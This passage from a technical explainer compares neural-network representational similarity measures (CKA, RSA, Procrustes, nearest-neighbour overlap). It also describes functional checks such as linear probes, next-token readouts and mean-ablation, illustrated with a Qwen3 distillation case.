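In *Measuring the Measures*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested how well several similarity measures, not including CKA, separate families of vision models such as convolutional networks and transformers. Across 35 models, they divided the gap between the average scores within and between families by the spread of those scores. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates the distances between examples, separated the families best, with a result of 3.95. A method that matches individual units reached 3.59, Procrustes 3.03 and linear regression 2.02. They assumed that models of the same family should be more alike,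 but acknowledged that different families may sometimes converge.

### Which second measure to use

| Question | Second measure |
|---|---|
| Do the low-variance components match as well? | Procrustes distance |
| Are the same examples close together? | Overlap of nearest neighbours |
| Do models of one design give similar outputs? | Distance correlation for language, Jaccard for vision, RSA for graphs |
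| Do vision models belong to different families? | RSA |
| Can a linear readout recover one representation from the other? | Linear regression, tested on new examples |

The output recommendations come from *ReSi*. In the calculated case, however, distance correlation and RSA would both be high because the shared feature causes most of the variation in distances, so agreement between CKA and either measure would only weakly support the score.

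Procrustes and nearest neighbours are more useful there. The normalised Bures similarity, which measures the quality of the best Procrustes fit, has a population value of 100/1,100, or 0.09. With 500 examples, chance would raise the measured value well above that, so this measure needs a shuffled baseline too. A rough calculation suggests that the two representations would share about 5% of each example's ten nearest neighbours, compared with 2% by chance. Such low overlap alongside a CKA of 0.91 would be a clear warning that the CKA score may be misleading.

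### Testing what the network uses

The functional test depends on the claim the CKA score is meant to support. To check whether two layers hold the same task information, one can train a linear classifier on each layer's activations and compare the classifiers' predictions on new examples. Checking whether the layers perform the same function requires changing their activations and observing the network's outputs.

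Reading activations without changing them can also reveal differences that CKA misses. Yang and colleagues did this with their Qwen3 student and teacher, whose middle layers had an average CKA of 0.98. On an arithmetic task, linear classifiers could read partial sums from early layers of both models, with 94 per cent accuracy by the teacher's layer 9 and over 80 per cent by the student's layer 7. But the models differed when the team translated each layer's activations into a predicted next token. The student's predictions began to match its eventual output gradually from layer 12, while the teacher's hardly matched its own until 63 per cent of the way through the network. The layers held similar information but seemed to be at different stages of using it.

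The team then paired each student layer with the teacher layer that had the highest CKA and trained the student to imitate it. Accuracy on a mathematics test peaked near 50 per cent at step 10 and collapsed by step 20. Much the same had happened when the team paired layers by depth, so choosing the highest CKA had not given the team pairs that were safe to train on.

A good test of a suspicious feature is to hold it at its mean and run the rest of the network as usual. This removes the variation that CKA measures but keeps the constant part, which the network may need. Setting the feature to zero would remove both, and doing so ruined accuracy in the earlier LLaMA 2 7B experiment.

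If holding the shared feature constant hardly changes a network's outputs, the network makes little use of the variation that produced the high score. If the outputs change a great deal, the feature is an important part of what the two networks share, and deleting it would hide real similarity. The same applies to dominant examples, which may be measurement errors or a rare kind of input that the network has to handle. Removing a feature or an example is therefore a diagnostic test, and the new score should appear beside the original. For the calculated case, a paper would report a debiased CKA of 0.91 with the shared feature and 0 without it, along with the effect on each network's outputs of holding that feature constant.
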